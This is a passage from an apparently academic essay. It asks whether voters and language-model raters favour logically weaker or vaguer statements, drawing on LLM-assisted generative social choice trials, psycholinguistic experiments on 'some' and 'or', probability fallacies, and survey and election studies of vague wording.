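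Using viewpoint ratings excludes tautologies, because the weakening premise fails for these ratings. Suppose the nine voters rate statements by the overlap formula instead of approving them. Each voter gives their own figure a 1 and the near-tautologies at most 0.05. If a slate leaves out "$20", the three people who want $20 can complain at θ = 1, and the same holds for the other two figures. Of the twenty slates, only {a, b, c} now satisfies BJR, and it has the lowest PAV score when the same people cast approval votes.

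The number of seats still matters with viewpoint ratings. With three seats the greedy process chooses the exact figures, but with one it would choose "$12, $15 or $20", as an egalitarian rule did earlier. More seats mean smaller groups, and a smaller group can more easily agree on something definite. But each statement can only be as specific as its group can agree on. If the three members of a group wanted $14, $15 and $16, the process would give them "$14, $15 or $16".

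### A trial on abortion policy

The latest version of *Generative Social Choice* reports an August 2024 trial by Fish and colleagues on abortion policy. The introduction to the 2025 follow-up instead describes a pilot on chatbot personalisation, the topic of an earlier version.

The researchers recruited 100 US residents whose gender and votes in the 2020 presidential election roughly matched those of the population. The participants answered four open questions, summed up their position in three sentences and rated five example statements. OpenAI's GPT-4o used their answers to draft new statements and predict each participant's ratings, and the greedy process selected five drafts. When tested on ratings withheld from it, the model ordered pairs of ratings correctly 86.7% of the time.

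The survey asked, "How well does this summary capture your viewpoint on abortion?" The seven possible answers were "very poorly", "poorly", "moderately", "well", "very well", "excellently" and "exceptionally". Fish and colleagues deliberately unbalanced the scale, with "well" as its midpoint, so that participants could distinguish a statement they generally agreed with from one that matched their view in detail. On an ordinary scale from "disagree" to "agree", participants might give both the top mark.

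The instructions also told participants that an ideal summary would perfectly capture all their thoughts and feelings, include their reasoning, and be concrete and actionable. Participants had to explain what the researchers would need to add or make more concrete. People given these instructions would presumably mark down a statement with little content, but this doesn't show how they would treat one if nobody had asked for detail.

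A new sample of 100 US residents then rated the five statements. The researchers assigned twenty people to each statement to make the average rating as high as possible. Fifty-four people said their assigned statement captured their view "exceptionally" and 30 said "excellently", which gives the paper's headline figure of 84%. Only one person chose an answer below "well".

The same people also rated five statements that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt containing all the first sample's answers. After the same kind of assignment, 78% felt "excellently" or "exceptionally" represented by this simpler slate, so most of the success doesn't depend on the greedy process. Much of it comes from having five statements and matching people to the one that suits them, since the average rating over all ten statements and all 100 people was only 2.74 on a scale from 0 to 6.

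Fish and colleagues also looked for complaints under BJR, using each slate's statements as alternatives to the other's. A complaint needed twenty people. The largest group they could find against their own slate had five, all of whom gave the top rating to a statement in the simpler slate calling for abortion to be illegal in all cases. The largest group against the simpler slate had nine. The check covers only ten statements, so it can't establish that either slate satisfies BJR.

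The selected statements were not near-tautologies. Three said that abortion should be legal and a woman's own decision, and one said that it should be illegal in most cases. The twenty people assigned to that statement were very critical of the other three. The fifth took a middle position, opposing abortion as a form of birth control but permitting it when the mother's life is in danger, or early in a pregnancy that results from rape or incest. Fish and colleagues note that it did not say whether abortion should be legal in other circumstances. It was therefore weaker than a complete policy, but still strong enough to divide the public.

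The trial shows that informative statements can get very high viewpoint ratings when each has to satisfy only a fifth of the participants. It can't show how badly a tautology would have done, because none of the ten statements came close to being one.

### What the models wrote without guidance

In tests before the trial, some of the model's drafts took no personal stance. One began "Abortion is a sensitive and controversial topic", which hardly anyone would dispute. Fish and colleagues added a filter for such drafts, but it removed none in the trial.

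Fish and colleagues instructed the model to write a paragraph that everyone in a given group would agree with, to be judged by the least satisfied member. The model had to include the points the members shared and leave out anything on which they fundamentally disagreed, which amounts to weakening a proposal by deleting clauses. These instructions could produce weak statements, but other parts of the method countered this. The model had to write as a single imaginary person with definite beliefs, and was not allowed to write sentences such as "Opinions vary about...". The software first sorted participants into groups with similar views, so the members of each group had more in common. It also drafted statements for groups of only five or ten people, because Fish and colleagues expected these to be more specific than statements for groups of twenty.

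In the follow-up, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia also observed a bias in the predicted ratings, in that language models "tend to rate short, generic statements more favorably". If a model standing in for a participant does this, it behaves as though the weakening premise were at least roughly true, even if the participant would not. The new system, PROSE, was more exposed to this bias than the earlier one because it worked from short texts such as drug reviews, without any example ratings from their writers.

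PROSE therefore asks the model for two scores between 1 and 6. Agreement measures how far the person would agree with the statement, and specificity measures how many details of the person's own text the statement contains. The predicted rating is

agreement − c × (6 − specificity)/5,

where c sets the size of the penalty. In the experiments c was 1, so even a completely general statement lost at most one point. Suppose a general statement scores 6 for agreement and 1 for specificity, while a detailed one scores 5 for both. With c at 1, the general statement still wins by 5.0 to 4.8. If c were 2, the detailed statement would win by 4.6 to 4.0. The penalty thus reduces the advantage of general statements without necessarily removing it. An outright tautology might do worse than this example suggests, because the agreement scale reserves its lowest score for statements that contradict the person's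 opinion or are irrelevant to it.

The follow-up also changed the drafting instructions. It used the prompt described earlier, which requires a single detailed stance, instead of asking for points that everybody accepts. The minimum length was ten words for drug reviews and eight for comments about a city.

These precautions suggest that an unguided language model writes generic statements often enough to concern the people who build these systems. That supports the availability premise, since a large pool of unguided drafts would probably contain some very weak statements. But neither paper reports how many drafts were generic or compares slates produced with and without the precautions.

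### Slates with a word budget

In PROSE, the organiser sets a budget of B words for the whole slate instead of fixing the number of statements, and a statement of w words needs about wn/B supporters. In the experiments with drug reviews, the budget was 160 words for 80 reviewers, so a 20-word statement needed ten supporters. The balanced assignment also changes so that longer statements represent more people. If nine out of ten people share an opinion, BJR with a word budget gives that opinion nine tenths of the words.

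Longer statements need more support, which can favour brevity over detail. PROSE first looks for statements that a large enough group would rate very highly, and lowers its standard only when it finds none. A long statement may suit many people without meeting the highest standard for enough of them. A short statement written for a few of those people may meet it and use up their share of the budget. When PROSE later lowers the standard, the long statement has too few supporters left. The follow-up reports that this happened repeatedly and left the slates somewhat fragmented. For example, one slate had two statements saying that a contraceptive pill worked well once the initial side effects passed, one using the words "settle down" and the other "subside".

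Some of the statements were extremely short, because PROSE drops the minimum length at its lowest rating level. One slate of drug reviews ended with the single word "Disappointing." That statement is not logically weak, since anyone pleased with the drug would reject it. By contrast, "Bowling Green desperately needs better traffic solutions", from a slate about a city in Kentucky, is a full sentence that few residents would likely dispute. The same slate also contained a demand for traffic cameras, which is a much stronger claim of about the same length.

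For comparison, the researchers ran a version of PROSE that aimed for five statements and put no limit on their length. The statements were long and detailed, but the last two on each of the three drug-review slates called the drug a "mixed bag". One said that "either it works wonders or wreaks havoc". The reviewers' ratings ranged from 1 to 10, so hardly any of them would deny that experiences varied. The prompt had forbidden the model to list several viewpoints, but the greedy process may explain why it did so anyway. Each round removes people who agree with one another, so those who remain for the last statements may have little in common. This would fit with the vaguest summaries coming last, if the slates list statements in the order they were selected.

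The version with a word budget produced 12 to 19 statements per slate. Its slates were a third to half as long as the five-statement slates, but they represented people better on all four datasets. On a scale from 1 to 6, the average rating of the assigned statement was 3.39 to 3.87 with the word budget and 2.76 to 3.20 with five longer statements. This is consistent with the idea that statements can fit smaller groups better.

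However, GPT-4o supplied these ratings too, and no participant saw the slates. The researchers used a different prompt from the one that guided the selection, and asked the model to list what each statement left out before rating it. They also tested both prompts on 51 people who had voted in the Polis conversation about the city. For 84% of them, each prompt gave higher average scores to statements they had voted for than to statements they had voted against. This shows that the model can often tell agreement from disagreement, but not that it marks down an agreeable but empty statement as much as a person would.

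## Laboratory experiments on how people judge weaker statements

Psychologists have long studied whether people mark down a true statement for saying too little. Most of their experiments are about animals, cartoon characters or the participants' own personalities rather than policy. But several compare answers to a stronger and a weaker statement under controlled conditions, which is the comparison needed to test the weakening premise.

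### "Some elephants are mammals"

"All elephants are mammals" entails "some elephants are mammals", given that there are elephants. If the weakening premise held for judgments of truth, everyone who accepted the first sentence would accept the second. In Ira Noveck's *When children are more logical than adults* (2001), French-speaking children of eight and ten mostly accepted sentences like "some giraffes have long necks", but the 15 adults accepted them only 41% of the time. In *Some utterances are underinformative* (Bott and Noveck, 2004), adults given no instructions on how to read "some" accepted "some elephants are mammals" and similar sentences at the same rate.

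Bull-Morales, Noveck and Bott ran three larger experiments in *Most pragmatic responses to underinformative some-statements are associated with scalar implicatures* (2026). Each participant judged ten underinformative "some" sentences and ten true "all" sentences about other animals and objects. After each answer, participants chose what the sentence meant.

| Participants | "All" sentences judged true | "Some" sentences judged true | "False" answers explained as "some but not all" |
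|---|---|---|---|
| 52 students | 92% | 58% | 74% |
| 103 students | 91% | 59% | 68% |
| 100 people recruited online | 93% | 66% | 61% |

The weaker sentences had 27 to 34 percentage points less support than the stronger ones.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained such reactions by assuming that speakers cooperate. *The why and how of experimental pragmatics* (Noveck and Sperber, 2007) quotes his first maxim of quantity as "Make your contribution as informative as is required". A host who knows that all the guests have arrived should therefore say so. If she says only that some have, her listeners infer that others haven't. Linguists call this inference a scalar implicature, because "some" and "all" belong to a scale of increasing strength, as do "or" and "and". Anyone who takes "some elephants are mammals" to mean "some but not all elephants are mammals" has good reason to call it false.

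"Some but not all" contradicts "all", so it isn't a weaker version of it. These participants therefore arguably never judged the weaker statement, which would leave the premise intact. But an organiser records answers to a text and can't see how each person read it, so the premise can still fail in practice. A resident who wants the city to repair all its bridges may vote against "the city should repair some of its bridges" because it sounds like a plan to neglect the rest.

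Researchers disagree about whether people who answer "false" have "some but not all" in mind. Mikhail Kissine and Philippe De Brabanter argued in 2023 that they don't, because most of the people who rejected such sentences in their experiments still chose "some, maybe all" as the meaning. Bull-Morales and colleagues reply that in one of those experiments 35% chose "some but not all" after answering "false", compared with 4% after answering "true". In their own experiments, 15% to 22% of "false" answers were followed by the choice "neither of the above". Some participants may simply have thought the sentence a silly thing to say, but the weaker statement loses support whichever explanation is right.

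Some people still support the weaker statement, however. In the experiment with 103 students, 43 answered "true" to at least nine of the ten sentences, 19 answered "false" to at least nine, and the other 41 were less consistent. A group of voters may therefore include many people for whom the weakening premise holds and a sizeable minority for whom it fails.

The inference from "some" to "not all" also depends on the situation. In an example from Noveck and Sperber, Henry has agreed to fetch the dessert as soon as the guests begin to arrive. When Jane shouts that some have arrived, he fetches it without wondering about the others. If he had just asked her whether everybody was there, he would conclude that somebody was missing. A ballot that shows "repair all the bridges" next to "repair some of the bridges" likewise makes a voter think about "all". Bull-Morales and colleagues included extra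 sentences with "all" to make participants think of this stronger alternative.

Bott and Noveck found that people who read "some" as "some but not all" took longer to answer, and that this reading became more common when people had more time. If voting works the same way, people who vote in a hurry would be more likely to accept weak statements.

Participants also have nothing at stake when they judge a sentence about elephants false. By contrast, a resident who thinks that only the modest bridge proposal can pass has a reason to support it, however it sounds.

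### How many answers to offer

Katsos and Bishop (2011), in *Pragmatic tolerance*, studied how people judge statements when they can answer "true, but you could have said more", an option a yes-or-no ballot lacks. They asked adults and five- to six-year-old children to help a cartoon caveman learn English. In one story, a dog painted a triangle and a heart. When asked what the dog had painted, the caveman mentioned only the triangle. He had weakened the full answer by leaving out part of it, as a drafter might weaken a proposal by dropping a clause.

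The first participants had to say whether the caveman was right or wrong. The 20 adults objected to every incomplete answer, though a third of their objections to answers like the one about the triangle were indirect, such as "yes, but he also painted the heart". The 20 children objected only 29% of the time.

Other participants rewarded the caveman with a small, a big or a huge strawberry. All 10 adults gave him the huge one for a complete answer, the big one for an incomplete answer and the small one for a false answer. Of the 18 children, 16 consistently gave the big one for incomplete answers, and the other two usually gave the small one. So children of this age notice when an answer says too little, but most don't think it bad enough to call "wrong". A test with only two possible answers therefore records their mild disapproval as full endorsement.

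Jasbi, Waldon and Degen (2019), in *Linking Hypothesis and Number of Response Options Modulate Inferred Scalar Implicature Rate*, directly varied how many answers people could choose from. Two hundred people recruited online judged guesses about the animals on a card. Some could answer only "wrong" or "right". Others could also answer "neither", or "kinda wrong" and "kinda right", or all three. The table shows how they judged two guesses about a card showing a cat and a dog.

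| Possible answers | "There is a cat": right | "There is a cat or a dog": right | "There is a cat": wrong | "There is a cat or a dog": wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 62% | 14% | 38% |
| 3 | 80% | 66% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 27% | 39% | 2% | 6% |
| 5 | 24% | 37% | 2% | 6% |

"There is a cat" entails "there is a cat or a dog", so the weakening premise predicts at least as much support for the second guess. This prediction fails when people have two possible answers, because support falls from 86% for the first guess to 62% for the second. With five possible answers, the result depends on what the organiser counts as support. If only "right" counts, the weaker guess wins by 37% to 24%. If everything except "wrong" counts, the stronger guess wins by 98% to 94%. If the organiser averages the answers, with "wrong" as 0, "right" as 1 and the others evenly spaced between them, the two guesses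 almost tie at 0.79 and 0.78. Jasbi and colleagues did not test whether the weaker guess's lead in "right" answers was reliable, and each group had only 43 to 54 people. But a designer should not expect a five-point ballot to pick the same winner as a yes-or-no ballot.

When the card showed only one of the two animals, nearly everyone given two possible answers called "there is a cat or a dog" right. With four possible answers, 26% of responses were "kinda right". The two-answer format had hidden a small penalty for the added alternative, whereas for the card with both animals it had turned mild dissatisfaction into rejection.

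The guesses came from a blindfolded character called Bob, because people normally take "A or B" to mean that the speaker doesn't know which is true, and the blindfold explained why Bob didn't know. Voters have no such explanation for why the author of a ballot statement wrote "or", so the word might reduce support for a statement more in a real vote.

Jasbi and colleagues suggest that participants judge how likely a helpful speaker would be to utter the sentence, rather than judging its truth directly. Participants answer "right" if that probability reaches some threshold, and each extra answer option adds another threshold. A simplified version of their model has three equally likely cards, one with a cat, one with a dog and one with both. A listener who takes each sentence literally considers all the cards it allows equally likely. A speaker who sees the card with both animals chooses each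 true sentence with a probability proportional to this listener's chance of picking the correct card after hearing it.

| Sentence | Listener's probability for the correct card | Speaker's probability of saying it |
|---|---|---|
| There is a cat and a dog | 1 | 0.43 |
| There is a cat | 1/2 | 0.21 |
| There is a dog | 1/2 | 0.21 |
| There is a cat or a dog | 1/3 | 0.14 |

"There is a cat or a dog" is true of all three cards, so in this small world it is a tautology, and the speaker is least likely to say it. This order agrees with the yes-or-no results. But if everyone judged by these probabilities, "there is a cat" would get at least as many top marks as "there is a cat or a dog", and it got fewer when there were four or five possible answers. So this simple version can't be the whole explanation. To the extent that it is right, people judge a statement much as Blair and Larson's models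 do, by how likely somebody with their information or opinion would be to produce the text.

### From "A" to "A or B"

Logicians call the step from "A" to "A or B" or-introduction. A drafter relies on this step when weakening a proposal by adding an alternative. The step is valid in standard logic, but many people hesitate to accept it.

In 1983 the psychologist Lance Rips asked people whether conclusions had to follow from given premises. He then fitted their answers to a model in which each rule of inference comes to mind with a certain probability. He estimated this probability at about 0.2 for or-introduction, the step from "A" to "A or B", and close to 1 for the step from "A and B" to "A". One would expect this pattern if people endorsed only parts of their own view, in Yablo's sense. The adults who corrected the caveman did object to a missing part, but they were judging an answer to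 a question rather than an inference.

Isabel Orenes and Philip Johnson-Laird proposed in 2012 that people resist or-introduction because "A or B" brings up a possibility that "A" excludes, namely that only B is true. They predicted that people would accept the step when the sentences' meaning ruled out this possibility, and their experiments supported the prediction. One such conclusion would be "she ate fruit or she ate an apple", drawn from "she ate fruit". Nobody can eat an apple without eating fruit, so the conclusion allows exactly the same cases as the premise. The conclusions that people readily accepted were therefore no weaker than their premises, so the result gives little support to the weakening premise.

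The wording of the task makes a large difference, however. Nicole Cruz, David Over and Mike Oaksford reported in 2017 that people readily accept or-introduction, the step from A to "A or B", when they are instructed to judge probability. They consider the step valid and think it sometimes seems odd only because someone who knows A would mislead others by asserting "A or B". This fits the earlier distinction between ways of reading a ballot. An organiser should expect the weakening premise to hold more often when voters judge how probable a statement is than when they say whether they agree with it. But participants in inference tasks see the premise and the conclusion together, whereas voters who see "$15" and, an hour later, "$15 or $18" have less reason to keep their answers consistent.

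### Stronger statements that seem more probable

People asked to judge probabilities don't always follow the laws of probability. In one of their 1983 experiments, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of these, 85% chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. They thought people were judging how much each option resembled Linda, and the added clause improves the resemblance.

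They found the same effect in a question about world politics, which is closer to the subject of a ballot. In 1982 they asked 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts, to estimate probabilities for the following year. Some estimated the probability of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and others estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The typical estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both. The invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made the combination easier to believe. A clause explaining how a proposal would work could add support in the same way, whereas in the clause model every added clause reduces support.

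Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter described a related error in 1993, which they called the disjunction fallacy. Participants read a short description of a student and ranked fields by how likely the student was to be studying them. They often ranked a subject such as literature above the humanities, which include it. "The humanities" works like a long list of subjects joined with "or", so these participants judged the weaker statement less probable than the stronger one.

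One objection is that participants read the options differently from the experimenters. By Grice's maxim, they may take "Linda is a bank teller" to imply that she isn't a feminist when another option says she is. Tversky and Kahneman changed the option to say that she was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the feminist movement, and 57% of participants still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable. So this reading may explain part of the effect but not all of it. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer argued in 1999 that the word "probable" also contributes to the effect, because in ordinary use it can mean plausible or well supported by evidence.

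People make this error much less often when they count people instead of judging probabilities. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, participants estimated how common heart attacks were among men in a health survey, and how common it was to be over 55 and have had a heart attack. When asked for percentages, 65% of participants gave the combination a higher figure than heart attacks alone. When asked how many men out of 100, only 25% did. An organiser might therefore make a statement's weakness easier to see by asking "How many of 100 possible outcomes would this statement allow?", although this question doesn't ask people what they want.

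These errors are counterexamples to the weakening premise, but they don't show that people would rank a tautology below a more specific statement. Even the weaker option, "Linda is a bank teller", is a strong statement, since it rules out almost every job she might have. People might well have ranked "Linda is a bank teller or she isn't" above both options. A vivid detail can raise a specific statement above a somewhat weaker one and still leave it far below a statement that everybody considers certain.

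### Descriptions that fit everybody

People may not notice how widely a description applies, so viewpoint ratings may not penalise near-tautologies as they should. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test. A week later he gave them all the same written sketch, which was supposedly based on each student's answers. Forer had taken most of its 13 sentences from a book on astrology. On a scale from 0 to 5, the students gave it an average of about 4.3 for how well it revealed their personality.

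One of the sentences said that the reader was sometimes outgoing and sociable and at other times reserved. It rules out only people who are always one or always the other, so among ordinary students it is nearly a tautology. Under the overlap formula, it would get a low rating. The students may have been rating more than the text, because each could remember particular parties and quiet evenings and read the sentence as describing them. Readers of "the wage should be fair" may also fill in details of their own.

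Forer's students had no accurate, detailed sketch for comparison. In a 1955 study by Norman Sundberg, students took a personality test and then chose between an interpretation of their own results and a generic one. They chose the generic one 59% of the time. The psychologist's interpretation may have been wrong or unflattering, so the study doesn't show whether people would prefer a generic statement to their actual view. People who know their own opinion about the minimum wage can check a statement against it more easily than they can check a claim about their character.

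People also rate a description as more accurate when they believe it is specific to them. In 1974, C. R. Snyder gave people the same horoscope. Those who thought it described people in general rated its accuracy at about 3.2 out of 5, while those who thought it was based on their exact date of birth rated it at about 4.4. This effect should be smaller in an ordinary vote, where participants know that everybody reads the same statement. The risk is greater if a system tells people that it has written a statement to represent them. Fish and colleagues' abortion survey asked readers for an explanation, which gave them a reason to look for what was missing. But the Forer experiments suggest that when people are asked only how well a statement fits, they can give a high rating to one that says almost nothing.

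High ratings may also reflect flattery or impressive wording. In 2015 Gordon Pennycook and colleagues asked 280 undergraduates to rate the profundity of ten sentences that websites had assembled at random from fashionable words, such as "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty". The average rating was 2.6 on a scale from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"), and about a quarter of the participants gave an average above 3. In a later experiment, participants found plain statements such as "Most people enjoy some sort of music" much less profound than the random sentences.

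The sentence about music is a near-tautology, and people marked it down because they saw that it was obvious. The random sentences have no clear meaning, so it is hard to say whether they are logically weak. Profundity is also different from agreement, and none of the sentences proposed a policy. Still, the contrast suggests that a question designed to penalise obvious statements could favour obscure ones. For example, a group asked for its most meaningful statement might reject "the minimum wage should be more than $1" and choose "dignity is the wage that fairness pays to the future".

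## Survey and election evidence on general and vague wording

Some opinion surveys ask the same people about a general principle and about a particular case of it. The general wording can be more abstract without being logically weaker, so each comparison needs checking.

### Principles and their applications

For *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, Prothro and Grigg (1960) interviewed 1% of the registered voters in two university towns, Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7% and 98.0% agreed with each of five general principles, such as "The minority should be free to criticize majority decisions". The interviewers also asked about ten applications of these principles. None of the ten drew the same answer from 90% of the voters in either town, and on six of them both towns were closer to an even split than to unanimity.

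Prothro and Grigg derived the specific applications from the general principles, so the applications are the logically weaker statements. The greater support for the principles therefore doesn't fit the near-tautology argument, although it appears to at first. For example, if every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy, and people who pay no tax are citizens, then those people should be allowed to vote in a city referendum on spending taxes.

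The derivation is less secure for some of the other applications. Majorities in both towns rejected all four in this table.

| Principle | Application | Does the principle entail it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy | People who pay no tax may vote in a referendum on spending taxes | Yes |
| Voters should choose public officials by majority | A legally elected Communist mayor may take office | Yes, if choosing officials includes letting them serve |
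| Minorities should be free to seek majority support for their opinions | A Communist may run for mayor | Only if this freedom includes standing for office |
| Every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy | A medical association may urge doctors to vote as a bloc | Doubtful, since a bloc might make influence less equal |

The first line is the clearest counterexample to the weakening premise. Even among highly educated voters, who gave the most democratic answers to every question, 75.8% in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee would have let only taxpayers vote. Since about 95% or more of all the voters accepted the principle, at least 70% must have accepted it and rejected something that follows from it. An organiser who chose between the two statements by support would have picked the stronger one by a wide margin.

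However, the voters may have understood the principle less strictly than it was worded. Prothro and Grigg suggest that people who would deny free speech to Communists were reacting to Communists rather than to free speech, which they endorsed in general. Similarly, someone who agrees that every citizen should have an equal chance may be thinking of ordinary elections and allowing for exceptions. In that case, the principle gains support because it is ambiguous, as "the wage should be fair" does.

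Herbert McClosky reported a similar gap between principles and applications in 1964. Femia's *Elites, Participation, and the Democratic Creed* (1979) disputes the theoretical and empirical soundness of both studies. The sample from the two university towns was unusual, but Prothro and Grigg expected its high level of education to produce more agreement on the applications than in a typical town.

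### Government in general and its programmes

General wording can also lose support. Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril argued in a 1967 book that Americans rejected big government in general but wanted much of what it did. In *Political Beliefs and Public Opinion* (1971), Free described the majority as "ideologically conservative" but "operationally liberal", because they supported vast welfare programmes.

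The book used Gallup surveys from 1964. Mayday Bookstore's blog review, *The Political Beliefs of Americans* (2017), reports that 75% agreed that the federal government was responsible for reducing unemployment, and 18% disagreed. Yet 76% also agreed that any able-bodied person who wanted to work could find a job and earn a living, and 21% disagreed. These opinions are in tension, but neither entails the other. Someone could think that jobs are available and that the government has a duty to keep them available.

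Support for particular programmes also does not imply support for a bigger government. Suppose three voters want the following changes to a budget, in billions of dollars.

| | Schools | Health | Roads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | +5 | +5 | −20 | −10 |
| Second voter | +5 | −20 | +5 | −10 |
| Third voter | −20 | +5 | +5 | −10 |

For each programme, two of the three want it expanded, but all three want the government to spend less in total. "The government should spend more in total" is more general than "the government should spend more on schools", but it is not a weakening, because the government could pay for the schools by cutting something else. A weakening would be "the government should spend more on at least one programme", which all three accept. Wanting every programme to grow and total spending to fall would be contradictory, but majorities for each programme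 don't show that anyone wants both.

Many individual Americans do hold both attitudes, though. *Symbolic ideology in the American electorate* (Ellis and Stimson 2009) describes the contradiction as a joint preference for conservative symbols and liberal policies. In a later book, Ellis and Stimson call these people "conflicted conservatives" and find that they remain numerous. Calling oneself a conservative may express attachment to a tradition or dislike of people who call themselves liberals, and it does not follow from any list of programmes.

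Free and Cantril's paradox is therefore weak evidence against the weakening premise. It does count against a rougher idea that an organiser might have, that more general wording always wins people over. A drafter who replaces "fund schools, clinics and roads" with "expand the role of government" may lose people who support all three.

### Why survey designers discard unanimous items

Survey designers usually want to measure how people differ, which they can't do with a statement that everyone accepts. Suppose 100 people answer an item. If 50 agree, the item separates 50 × 50 = 2,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs of respondents. If 98 agree, it separates only 98 × 2 = 196 pairs, and if all agree, it separates none. Designers call an item's ability to separate respondents its discrimination, and they drop items that have too little of it.

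Groups also can't differ much on an item with almost unanimous support. If two groups are the same size and 98% of all respondents agree, the groups' agreement rates can differ by at most four percentage points (100% and 96%). This helps to explain why Prothro and Grigg found that agreement with the five principles did not depend on education, income, town or party. Large differences were hardly possible with agreement that high, though they took the result as a sign that the principles belonged to a shared culture. On each of the ten applications, by contrast, voters with more education gave noticeably different answers from those with less.

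A test of political outlook needs items that people with different outlooks answer differently. In 1964, the conservative philosopher James Burnham claimed to have a more accurate way to identify liberals than asking people what they call themselves. YouGov's *Does a 1964 test for liberals and conservatives work in 2026?* revisits his test. A belief that liberals and conservatives share would be useless in such a test, however important it was.

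An organiser looking for common ground would keep many of the items that a survey designer discards because nearly everyone accepts them. But wide agreement doesn't show why people accept an item. It may be a near-tautology or a strong principle whose consequences they haven't considered. Asking about a specific application can help distinguish the two, as it did in Ann Arbor and Tallahassee.

If survey designers remove near-tautologies before fieldwork, published results will contain few direct comparisons between a near-tautology and an informative statement.

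### A vague position as a lottery

Election candidates can choose how precisely to state their positions. In Shepsle's *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972), a candidate may take a single position or offer a lottery over several. Voters know the lottery's probabilities and judge a vague candidate by the average utility of the policies that might result.

Suppose Gwen wants a minimum wage of $15. One candidate promises $17. The other promises "between $15 and $19", and Gwen considers $15, $17 and $19 equally likely. The expected wage is $17 under either candidate. Let d be the distance in dollars between a wage and $15.

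| Gwen's utility | Precise promise of $17 | Vague promise of $15 to $19 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| −d² | −4 | (0 − 4 − 16)/3 = −6.67 | the precise promise |
| −d | −2 | (0 − 2 − 4)/3 = −2 | neither |
| −√d | −1.41 | (0 − 1.41 − 2)/3 = −1.14 | the vague promise |

In the first line Gwen is risk-averse. Each further dollar away from $15 hurts her more than the last, so the risk of $19 outweighs the chance of $15. She would even prefer a precise promise of $17.50, which has a utility of −6.25, to the vague one. In the last line she is risk-seeking, because once a wage is wrong she cares less about how wrong it is. A precise promise of $15 would beat the vague promise in all three lines, since she could only lose by gambling.

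The vague promise is logically weaker than "$17". If Gwen is risk-averse, she likes the vague promise less, so the weakening premise fails for the same reason as it does under Jeffrey's averaging of desirabilities.

Shepsle shows that a vague challenger can beat an incumbent who stands at the median voter's position. He models vagueness as a lottery over positions, and a lottery centred on the median can win if most voters are risk-seeking over a range around it. But researchers have commonly assumed that voters are risk-averse, which makes the frequent vagueness of real candidates hard to explain. Page (1976), in *The Theory of Political Ambiguity*, also objects that the lottery theory makes no strong predictions and can explain only some kinds of ambiguity.

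### Experiments with vague candidates

Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, tested how voters react to vague positions. In August 2007 they surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,001 US adults about government services. Respondents first chose one of seven policies, from a large increase in services to a large decrease. They then chose between a candidate who stood at one of the seven points and a vaguer candidate whose position covered three neighbouring points, such as one who wanted to increase services without saying by how much. Half the respondents saw the candidates' party labels, and the other half saw only letters.

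Tiemann (2025), in *Vote choice under certainty, risk, and uncertainty*, repeated the main comparisons with 1,593 German voters surveyed in 2021. He used an eleven-point left-right scale without party labels. The table gives the share of respondents who chose the vague option when the precise position and the middle of the vague range were equally far from their own.

| Positions | US, no party labels | US, party labels | Germany, no party labels |
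|---|---|---|---|
| The precise position is the middle of the vague range | 32% | 50% | 51% |
| The voter stands midway between the two | 64% | 62% | 50% |

The first line compares a statement with a logically weaker version of it, because any policy at the precise point also lies in the vague range. If the weakening premise held and indifferent people chose at random, at least half the respondents should have picked the vague option. In the US sample without party labels, only 32% did. Under a voting rule based on pairwise majorities, like Schulze's, the weaker statement would have clearly lost. But the German voters split almost evenly, so the result may depend on how the options were presented. Tomz and Van Houweling suspect that when vagueness was the only difference between the candidates, some respondents took its mention as a criticism.

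In the second line, the two positions are on opposite sides of the voter, so neither entails the other. The US preference for the vague candidate in this case is therefore not direct evidence about weakening, and it did not appear in Germany.

Tomz and Van Houweling found that respondents chose the vague candidate half the time across all the positions tested. They also asked many respondents to choose between the same two positions with and without the vagueness. Without party labels, 39 of the 207 people who could have switched to the vague candidate did so, and 35 of the 275 who could have abandoned that candidate did. The net gain from vagueness was 0.8 percentage points without party labels and 2.1 points with them. Respondents' choices depended far more on how close a candidate's position was to their own than on how precise it was.

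Shepsle's model predicts that attitudes to risk explain who likes vagueness. In the survey without party labels, people who said they preferred to avoid risks were 9 percentage points less likely to choose the vague candidate. People who were extremely sure of their own position were also 9 points less likely to do so, though this estimate was not quite statistically reliable. But James Druckman and colleagues found no link with risk aversion in new data they collected in 2019 (p = 0.784), according to *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications. This casts doubt on the model's explanation, even if its arithmetic is correct.

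Some respondents chose the vague candidate even when this could only bring a worse policy, which is hard to reconcile with any version of the model. In these cases, the precise candidate held exactly the respondent's position, and the vague candidate's range was centred on the same point. In the US, 25% of respondents in this situation chose the vague candidate when no party labels were shown, and 40% did when they were. In Germany, about half of the 148 people in this situation did. Carelessness may account for some of these choices. Tomz and Van Houweling also suggest that voters value flexibility and expect a candidate with a broad position to adapt when circumstances change.

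The vague positions in these experiments were far from tautologies, since they ruled out four of the seven policies in the US and eight of the eleven positions in Germany. Actual candidates are rarely much vaguer. Tomz and Van Houweling classified 429 statements about future tax policy from the debates of the 2008 US presidential campaign. On a seven-point scale, 47.8% of the statements took a single position, 41.0% covered three points and 10.3% covered four. Only 0.9% left all seven open. Candidates want votes and could easily have avoided committing to anything, so this is some evidence that an empty position is not the most popular one. However, a debate also puts pressure on candidates to answer, and voters compare them with rivals who may be more specific.

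### Known ranges and unexplained silence

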